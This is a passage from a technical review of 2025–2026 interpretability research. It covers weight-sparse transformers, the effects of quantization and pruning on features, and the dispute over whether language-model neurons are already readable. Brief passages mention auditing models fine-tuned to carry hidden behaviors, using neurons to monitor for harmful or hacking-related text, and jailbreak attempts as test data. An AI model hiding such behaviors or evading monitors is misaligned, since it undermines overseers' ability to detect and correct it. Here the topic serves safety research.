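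The new function seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalization step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size, restored the lost performance. Models with up to 50 billion weights then performed like ordinary ones within about 5% of their size.

In a blind test, members of the team spent a minute or two on each neuron, looking for one rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They found one for about 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model the gap was smaller, 42% compared with 33%, or about five of the 60 neurons they checked in each model.

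Elhage and colleagues concluded that the new function makes some features clearer but hides others in small activations. The normalization step scales up whatever the function has shrunk, so features spread over many neurons can still reach the next layer. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalization, far more of its weak activations had nothing to do with those words. The researchers later became more pessimistic about their test because it covers only the strongest activations. Performance recovered only when the models could use superposition again, which is circumstantial evidence that they needed it.

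### Holding most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI later tried a stricter constraint. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they trained transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at exactly zero. A neuron with few nonzero weights can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many of them.

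After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell steadily over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each update still applied to every weight, so a zeroed weight could return if its update was large enough. They also limited nonzero activations to about one in four.

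To measure legibility, they wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could still do it:

1. They divided the network into nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.
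2. They gave every node a switch. A node that is switched off stays at its average activation, whatever the input.
3. An optimizer chose the switches to minimize the task's loss plus a penalty for each node left on, until it had the smallest set that reached a loss of 0.15. This corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

A circuit consists of the nodes left on and the edges between them, and its size is the number of edges. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, so the rest of the network could not do the task well without them.

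### A circuit with nine edges

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It relies on an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Each token has a key and a value, and the head copies values from the tokens whose keys match the current token's query.

In the first neuron layer, one neuron is positive for either kind of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron as its key and the second as its value. The final token always has the same positive query, so the head finds the opening mark, copies its type and makes the matching closing mark more likely. The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, so someone tracing them without knowing the task would have few connections to check.

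Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. The researchers suspected that this method would fail on very long lists, which should dilute the average. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability, so understanding the sparse network helped predict a mistake in ordinary ones.

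However, this circuit is harder to isolate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace it without starting from the task. Even these simple circuits each took a researcher about a day of work. In circuits for more complex tasks, some nodes still mix several concepts.

### Paying with width

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but raised the loss, as the density argument predicts. When Gao and colleagues widened a network and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both the loss and the circuit size fell.

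The wider network has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible positions for them. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording each one's position takes about 11 bits, on top of the bits for its value. Two networks with the same number of nonzero weights can therefore have different description lengths. Here the wider network had the longer description, and it predicted better and was easier to read.

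Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping their sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The models also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to help interpret a dense one, training the sparse model together with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the "quote type" in the sparse model and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

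### Single weights and single neurons

A weight that has a clear role in one task may do something else in other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore looked for descriptions of weights that hold across a model's whole training distribution. They set one weight to zero, collected the places where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify such places. The program passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only in the places it identified recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%.

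On Gao and colleagues' strictest measure, which averages ten samples of new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of their models passed. In a sparse model that Drori trained on simple stories in 2026, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so about 20 of every 1,000 are nonzero. Two of those 20 have an explanation and 18 do not. Of every 1,000 weights in the dense model, 15 have an explanation and 985 do not. Part of the difference arises because removing a single weight from a dense model usually changes very little, which leaves little to explain.

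Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited the number of active neurons instead. They trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each neuron layer, and let only the eight most active pass on a signal for each token. In an automated test like the one for autoencoder directions, using a language model's descriptions of the neurons to sort new examples into active and inactive gave the right answer 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. A dense model with equally wide layers scored 66.7%, so most of the gain came from the sparsity rather than the width.

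They also fitted a formula for the loss to 35 models:

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015),

where K is the number of active neurons and M is the number of neurons divided by the width of the residual stream. By this formula, reducing K from 64 to 8 without raising the loss takes about 2.3 times as many neurons. This makes sparsity look cheaper than it is, because a model with 64 active neurons is already very sparse. The dense model with the same loss had 1,024 neurons per layer, so the full price was eight times as many.

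### Squeezing a readable layer

Korznikov and colleagues used the same model to test the opposite change directly. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the outputs of one of the model's sparse layers, which had 8,192 neurons. The dense layer did so with an error of about 8% of the variance. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from roughly 150 sparse neurons, and each sparse neuron was spread mainly over about 20 dense ones. For example, one dense neuron combined four sparse neurons that respond to "own", "they", "together" and "upon", each in connection with different continuations.

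Bereska and colleagues found that dropout can make neurons polysemantic without packing in more features, but here the cause was clearly the smaller space. Each dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it had absorbed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Someone who knew the original neurons could therefore work out much of what a dense one does.

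Without that knowledge, the sparse layer's output is hard to decode. The layer's 8,192 neurons write to a residual stream with only 256 dimensions, or 32 directions per dimension, so the stream is densely packed even though the neurons are readable. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on this output and gave it the correct numbers of total and active directions. The directions it found had an average cosine similarity of only 0.47 to the true ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.71, so knowing how the layer computes its output evidently helps separate the features.

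### Rounded and pruned models

Developers often shrink finished models to make them cheaper to run. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits, and pruning sets the less important ones to zero. A pruned model also has sparse weights, but unlike Gao and colleagues' models, it was not trained to work with few connections, so there is less reason to expect its circuits to be simple.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded Gemma-2-2B's 16-bit weights to fewer bits and applied the original model's sparse autoencoder to the rounded versions. A feature counted as surviving if its activations correlated above 0.9 with those from the original model on the same text.

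| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 6 bits, the model predicted almost as well as before, but nearly half of its features had changed noticeably. None of their correlations fell below 0.5, so they were degraded but not lost. The apparent improvement at 7 bits suggests that small differences in perplexity mean little here.

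These results should concern anyone who studies a full-precision model and then deploys a rounded one. But they do not show that the rounded model is harder to read, because a new autoencoder might find features in it that are just as clear.

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, trained new autoencoders on pruned models. They removed half the weights of Llama 3.2 1B with Wanda, which scores each weight by its size and the strength of its input. This tripled the perplexity, from 17.7 to 53.1, but 71% of the original features still had a close match among the new autoencoder's features. Rare features survived best, with matches for 91% of the rarest fifth and 23% of the most common fifth. Borobia and colleagues suggest that common features depend on weights that many features share, which makes them easier to disrupt.

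The high survival rates probably depend on starting both autoencoders from the same weights. Even on the same model, autoencoders with different random starting weights shared fewer than 4% of their features by this measure. A rare feature also gets few updates during training, so its direction may match simply because it stayed close to where it started.

A better test of legibility is how well a new autoencoder can reconstruct the pruned model's activations, but the results conflict. The unexplained share of the variance fell from 37% to 24% in a heavily pruned Gemma 3 1B, but rose from 36% to 49% in Llama after a cruder form of pruning. Both pruned models were useless, with perplexities of about 111,000 and 2,600 respectively, so neither result applies to a pruned model that still works.

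### How much redundancy is left?

Quantization works because many of the bits in trained weights have little effect on the model's performance. Halving the precision of Gemma's weights to 8 bits raised its loss by only about 0.03 nats per token. Pruning can also do little damage. When Borobia and colleagues removed 30% of Llama's weights with Wanda, its perplexity rose only from 17.7 to 20.9. A shortest program has no redundancy, so similar changes would probably break it. Ordinary training therefore leaves the weights far from an ideal code, and a network may have room for a more readable layout.

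But weights can have spare bits even when the activations have no spare room. Rounding errors in many weights partly cancel out, so a layer can work with imprecise weights even if it represents hundreds of features per dimension.

### Distillation and long training

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one's outputs. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) compares GPT-2 with DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. One of the two circuits it examines disappeared, and the other moved into the smaller model's remaining layers. An explanation of the large model may therefore be wrong for the small one, even when the two models give similar answers. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training the small model to imitate the large one's circuits as well, and reports that this gives better performance than imitating outputs alone. Neither comparison shows whether distilled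 models are harder to read than ordinary models of the same size.

There is even less evidence on long training, although the density argument applies most clearly to models that improve without getting wider. Gao and colleagues mention in an appendix that training their sparse models on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This is what we would expect if the argument is right, but the remark is brief and concerns an unusual kind of model.

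### Compression or hardware?

Some of the drawbacks of a readable network do come from compression. Gao and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues both found that making a network of fixed size sparser raised its loss. A developer can make up for this by widening the network, as with the model trained on children's stories, which had eight times as many neurons.

Widening a weight-sparse model takes so much extra compute largely because of the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply whole blocks of numbers, zeros included. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, they perform 1,000 multiplications for each useful one. Gao and colleagues note that an Nvidia H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second in its units for dense matrices, but only about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip, where it could skip the zeros. Their training method adds to the inefficiency because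 it calculates updates for all the weights and leaves many neurons inactive. Special hardware would help, but they expect some inefficiency to remain because a chip needs extra wiring to send scattered weights to the right place.

Sparsity in larger units is easier to exploit. In *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, Schug (2026) replaced each neuron layer with a large pool of neurons and a small gating network that selects a few of them for each token. The largest models used less than 0.1% of these layers' weights at a time. In comparisons with up to 4 billion weights, the sparse models had lower perplexity than dense models that used the same number of arithmetic operations, but they would not necessarily train faster on current hardware.

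The selected neurons are also linear, so once the gate has selected them, the layer is a linear map. This makes the layer easier to analyze. It also improved prediction, since adding a nonlinear function raised the perplexity from 18.2 to at least 20.6. Schug tested legibility only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories. The gate tended to select similar neurons for related words, such as "dog" and the names of other animals, but the closest matches for "wore" were unrelated. Schug did not compare the model with a dense one.

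Compression therefore makes sparsity hurt performance when a network's width is limited, but not necessarily when the amount of arithmetic is limited. Weight-sparse transformers need a hundred to a thousand times as much computation as comparable dense networks, probably mostly because current hardware and training methods are designed for dense networks. More efficient sparse computing would not be enough if the gains in legibility fade as models grow. Researchers tested only one of these methods, the softmax linear unit, at 50 billion weights, and most of its advantage had disappeared at that size.

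## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons hold unrelated concepts

Most researchers assumed that the neurons of ordinary networks mix too many unrelated concepts to be readable, and weight-sparse transformers and similar designs were meant to fix this. In 2026 several groups questioned the assumption. They reported that people can understand most neurons in ordinary language models, and one researcher argued that networks short of space don't mix unrelated concepts at all. If that is right, the pessimistic argument loses its main support for the claim that a denser code is harder to read.

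### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers had mostly traced circuits through the directions that sparse autoencoders learn. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether plain neurons would work as well. They gave Llama 3.1 8B a simple subject-verb agreement task, in which the model should prefer "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". Harder versions put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

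Let m be the margin by which the model prefers the correct verb form. For a circuit C, they calculated

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model, ∅ is the model with every unit held at its average activation, and m(C) is the margin when only the circuit's units can vary. If the full model has a margin of 4, the averaged model 0 and the circuit 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. They applied the same formula to the model without the circuit. A result near zero there means that the rest of the network can't do the task.

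Earlier comparisons had put neurons at a disadvantage by measuring the neuron layer's output instead of the neurons' activations. A weight matrix lies between the two, so one active neuron can change all 4,096 output coordinates, and a circuit made of those coordinates needs many of them. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap by changing how they estimated each neuron's effect. Their method, RelP, replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations for the given sentence, then multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by its estimated influence on the margin. About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons then gave almost perfect scores on both measures.

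Circuits made of sparse autoencoder directions were about as large as those made of neurons, even though the autoencoders had 32,768 directions per layer and the model has only 14,336 neurons per layer. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error. But subject-verb agreement depends only on whether the subject is singular or plural, and the parts of a small circuit may not be recognizable. A second task, naming the capital of the state that contains a given city, is more informative about this. Small groups of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as going from the city to the state, and changing those neurons changed the answer.

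### The cat-and-car neuron

The most famous polysemantic neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It is in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Olah's group studied in detail. Nick Cammarata helped make the neuron famous while working with Olah at OpenAI. He later moved to the interpretability company Goodfire, and in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he retracted the interpretation of the neuron as polysemantic and much of what had followed from it.

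The neuron detects V shapes, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article about the essay in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. The pointed face of a fox, a flame and the spray from a fireboat all activate it, while round objects suppress it. Researchers had missed this because they relied on synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts to excite a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training set is full of cats and dogs, so the algorithm tends to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron responds to something else. Cammarata kept the activations from the synthetic images closer to those that real photographs produce, and also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

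Cammarata reinterprets a second example in the same way. In 2019 he and Olah found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature there, in superposition, for later layers to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to Leiphone, the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, such as dogs' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published case.

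Both reinterpretations came after the fact, and a determined person can find something in common between almost any two objects. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of risk to a well-known demonstration in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon and found brain activity that seemed to predict the people's emotions, because the standard analysis did not correct for the number of places tested. According to Méloux and colleagues, several interpretability methods produce equally plausible explanations for networks with random weights. The V-shape explanation is better than a label invented to fit cats and cars, since it also fits flames and water jets. Still, two corrected examples show only that the original evidence for superposition was weak, not that superposition is absent elsewhere.

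### Broader concepts instead of unrelated ones

Cammarata therefore trained new versions of the network. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. In a version with more modern design choices but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons. He then varied the size over a 300-fold range and found the network broadly readable throughout. Smaller versions had coarser concepts. For example, one neuron in a smaller version might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version had separate neurons for particular kinds.

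Leiphone describes a more extreme test, in which Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still easy to interpret, but they responded to broader features. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten earlier neurons that had each detected curves at a particular angle.

The density argument assumes that a neuron is hard to read if it responds to many kinds of object, but that depends on how similar the kinds are. Suppose a network has 100 neurons to represent 1,000 kinds of object, or ten kinds per neuron. Under superposition, one neuron might respond to sports cars, violins and eight other unrelated things, so someone who discovered that it responds to sports cars couldn't guess the rest. On Cammarata's account, the neuron responds to ten similar cars, so a single label covers all ten.

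The two accounts also differ about what a small network does badly. In the toy model, interference between unrelated features adds errors to the small network's predictions. If Cammarata is right, the small network's concepts are mainly vague, and a larger network predicts better because its concepts are more specific. Better compression would then go together with clearer neurons. Leiphone reports that he told readers that better models are easier to interpret, which agrees with the rising part of Olah's curve.

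This is a serious challenge to the density argument for networks that improve by getting bigger. It applies less to networks that improve at a fixed width, for example through longer training, which are the argument's main concern. A network with one neuron for ten similar cars still has to tell them apart if doing so would lower its loss. It could do this by combining several broad neurons, much as the human eye distinguishes colors by comparing the responses of three types of cone, each sensitive to a wide range of wavelengths. Each neuron could then be easy to describe, even though no single neuron would be enough to identify the car.

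The test with ten neurons is also weaker evidence against superposition than it appears. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks mixed features only when those features were rare, and curves are common in photographs, so the toy model doesn't clearly predict that curve features would mix. Olah expected features in language models to occur much more rarely. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a language model's readable wide layer into a narrow one, they got mixed neurons that look a lot like arbitrary packing. But the narrow layer had to copy the wide layer's output, while Cammarata's network could learn broader concepts of its own. Retraining an entire language model with very narrow neuron layers would be a fairer test of the two accounts.

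### Recursive generalization

Some neurons in ordinary networks do respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata attributes most of them to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to more things during training. A neuron in one language model started by detecting the letters "iy". It grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense, although the first and last patterns have nothing obvious in common. Leiphone gives a longer example, in which a neuron that detects rapeseed flowers comes to respond to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli.

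A chain of that length could connect almost any two concepts, so the endpoints alone are no evidence for the theory. Evidence would come from seeing the steps appear in order as the network trains. Cammarata has watched neurons grow in this way and reports that the pattern holds wherever he has looked, including in the least legible neurons of the original InceptionV1. But knowing why a neuron responds to broccoli doesn't make "rapeseed flowers" a useful label for it, because predicting what the neuron will do still requires the full list of branches.

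For modern language models, the essay offers a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Each neuron in this model calculates two weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x).

The SiLU function turns strongly negative numbers into values near zero, so the sum g·x acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the activation a can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs often have different roles. Cammarata calls them poles and counts them separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main role (often with minor related ones), about 7% have two related roles, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

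In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The models, the tools and the criterion have all changed since, and it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the difference. Cammarata acknowledges that the number of jobs a neuron has depends on how weak an activation still counts. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tools can mislead in either direction. One of them reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often predicting the word "boat". He advises treating the percentages as a rough indication. Even if they are accurate, they leave a lot unexplained, since Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and 2 to 4% of their poles is between 66,000 and 131,000.

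### Testing the descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, followed in November 2026 with *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements that depend less on judgment. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and first tested how many neurons matter at any moment. In each layer, they set the weakest 92.2% of activations among the selected experts' neurons to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%.

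They call this effect modest, and it is for so large a cut, but it is less small by the standards of pretraining. A 2.9% rise would take GPT-4.5's log-perplexity from 0.876 to 0.901, about the level of GPT-4o and o3, and so cancel OpenAI's pretraining gains from those models to GPT-4.5. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the models and texts are different. But it suggests that the weak activations together account for some of the difference between a good compressor and a slightly worse one.

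To find out how many roles a neuron has, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier parts of the network drove it each time it activated, and which later parts used its output. They grouped activations with similar circuits into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One neuron, for example, had a dominant mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

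AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Another model, given only the description, judged whether a passage would make the neuron fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison. That accuracy would be less useful for finding a rare event in a large collection of documents. Suppose a neuron fires in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. The judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 passages and wrongly flag 4,995 others.

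Two further tests are harder to pass with a vague description. In the first, the researchers silenced a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. In the second, a model used the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens did, which would be unlikely if the descriptions were wrong.

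Together, these results are much better evidence than plausible labels, but they apply mainly to strong activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, where neurons have most of their influence. Weaker activations are harder to describe. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

### Unrelated inputs, one output

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons output, rather than what activates them. A neuron with activation a adds a·w to the residual stream, where w is a vector that stays the same whatever makes the neuron fire. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel author John. The two have no connection in meaning, but in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the prediction. An automated description based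 on what activates this neuron didn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. In Elhage and colleagues' toy networks, some neurons contributed to the outputs for two unrelated features at once. If language models relied heavily on this form of computation in superposition, their neurons should add two unrelated concepts at once much more often than Shone and Dunlap found.

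Whether the "John" neuron is polysemantic depends on what it is used for. It clearly explains why the model wrote "John", but someone monitoring neurons for signs of hacking would get a false alarm from a discussion of the Bible. The results in a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), fit this difference. Selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. For steering a model's behavior, where only the output matters, neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

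Facts were more spread out. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. Most of these neurons stood for concepts related to the fact, so their individual contributions were readable even though the fact could not be read in any one place.

### What the critics dispute

The essay drew an unusually strong reaction for interpretability research. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an MIT Technology Review article that quotes one researcher calling the essay a major moment in scientific history and three others who disagree. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch that doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the overall picture of the field much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand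 less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

Potts's criticism came before the companion paper, which tests part of the hunch. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two measure different things. A person could label nine out of ten neurons well and still be unable to explain how a model arrives at almost any of its answers. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata agrees that some readers took his claims too far and that clean neurons are not a complete solution, and he considers it an open question how important combinations of neurons are.

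Another objection concerns the texts behind the results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post of November 14 (testingthewaters, 2026), points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behavior, while ordinary text mostly produces ordinary behavior. An explanation is useful only if it reveals more than a reader could learn from the prompt. The post lists kinds of text that would make a harder test, including patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, random words, system prompts, attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and "glitch tokens" (rare tokens that make a model behave strangely).

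This worry has a precedent, as Shone and Dunlap mention that earlier researchers found the explanation of a neuron can change with the dataset. Text written to activate a neuron as strongly as possible goes beyond an ordinary corpus, but the neuron's description guides the writing, so the test is unlikely to uncover a role the description omits. The more relevant evidence is that neurons helped Shone and Dunlap's auditor find hidden behaviors in models that researchers had fine-tuned to have them. These behaviors are unusual by design, but the auditor could compare each neuron with its counterpart in the model before fine-tuning, which an auditor of a new model generally can't do.

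### Twenty-three models

The companion paper's figure for sparsity came from one model. In late November, the group inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026). Seventeen were dense and six were mixtures of experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The group limited the rise in each model's loss to 2.9%, rather than fixing the share of neurons to keep, and found the smallest share of the strongest neurons the model could keep on each token within that limit.

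In all four families of dense models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. By this measure bigger models are sparser, as the optimists would expect. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other families.

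| Family | Number of weights | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Much of the difference between the families comes from their different ranges of model sizes. The largest Gemma has 100 times as many weights as the smallest, while the Granite models differ by a factor of four. In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the number of weights.

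The 2.9% allowance is also smaller in absolute terms for a large model, because its loss starts lower. The small refinements that make a large model better than its predecessors are probably the first to be lost. The largest Gemma might need far fewer than 286,000 neurons to predict only as well as the smallest one. The measurement therefore counts the neurons needed to explain everything a model can do, and a model that can do more needs more of them. It doesn't show whether the same ability takes more neurons in a larger model.

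inneratom-ai also recounted the neurons in the model that Goodfire had used. In each layer, Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts, which is 7.8%. They had left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. With its 512 neurons included, the model kept 832 out of 4,608, or about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all of these neurons together, 12% were enough to stay within the same loss. That is still fewer than in the dense models of the Gemma family, so the correction weakens Goodfire's result without overturning it.

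Mixtures of experts can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends an expert almost nothing but "the" and "a", the strongest activations of every neuron in that expert will fall on very few different words, even if the neuron would have responded to many others. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with k-means clustering instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so grouping the tokens accounted for much of the apparent selectivity. They have not repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. They also have not tested Cammarata's estimate of 90%, which is the subject of a labeling study they have announced.

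### Readable neurons and very long explanations

If every neuron in the largest Gemma had an accurate ten-word description, the descriptions of the neurons needed for one token would total nearly 2.9 million words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take about 190 hours, and they would still not explain how the neurons affect one another. There are about 40 billion pairs of needed neurons in different layers. Most pairs surely interact very little, but somebody has to find out which ones matter. Cammarata hopes that AI agents, which already write the descriptions, will do this kind of work too.

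Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to explain why Llama chose "are" over "is", and 200 ten-word descriptions take eight minutes to read. Two differences in method explain much of the difference between this count and inneratom-ai's 286,000. Arora and colleagues asked only why the model favored one verb form over the other, and ignored what makes a verb likely in the first place. They also held the other neurons at their average activations, which preserves much of their routine effect, while inneratom-ai set them to zero. An explanation can therefore be short if the question is narrow, and few people need to know everything that goes into a token. Narrow explanations work well when someone already has a question, such as why a model gave a particular answer, but badly for discovering problems nobody has thought of.

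### The residual stream

Linda Linsefors, a researcher who has built toy models of computation in superposition, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, at least in networks that are close to full capacity (*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, 2026). Linsefors argues that if both were in superposition, interference would add too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the superposition saved. Linsefors adds that a Goodfire method for dividing a network's weights into separate components found fewer active components than there are neurons, so components would not need to share neurons.

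Space is much scarcer in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons for each dimension. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so these neurons write to a common space. Arora and colleagues suggest that individual neurons are meaningful units because each one applies its nonlinear function to a single number. The residual stream has no comparable operation that singles out its individual coordinates. Korznikov and colleagues' sparse model had both readable neurons and a crowded stream, which a sparse autoencoder largely failed to untangle.

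A researcher can avoid part of this difficulty by interpreting the neurons and ignoring the stream. But attention heads also read from the stream and write to it, and they have no neurons of this kind. The counts of needed neurons therefore can't settle whether the stream gets more crowded as models improve. The smallest Gemma 3 has 18 layers and a stream of 640 dimensions, and the largest has 62 layers and 5,376 dimensions. From the smallest model to the largest, the number of needed neurons per dimension of the stream falls from about 1.2 to 0.9 within an average layer, but rises from about 22 to 53 over all layers.

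The larger model's stream would be slightly less crowded if each layer's contributions mattered only to the next layer or two, but more than twice as crowded if they all had to remain readable until the end. Both estimates assume that every neuron writes something different. If 286,000 neurons each wrote an equally strong signal in a random direction, the interference with any one signal would be about seven times as strong as the signal, and no later layer could read it with a single dot product. Many of the neurons must therefore write much the same thing as others, write very faintly, or write things that no later layer has to read separately.
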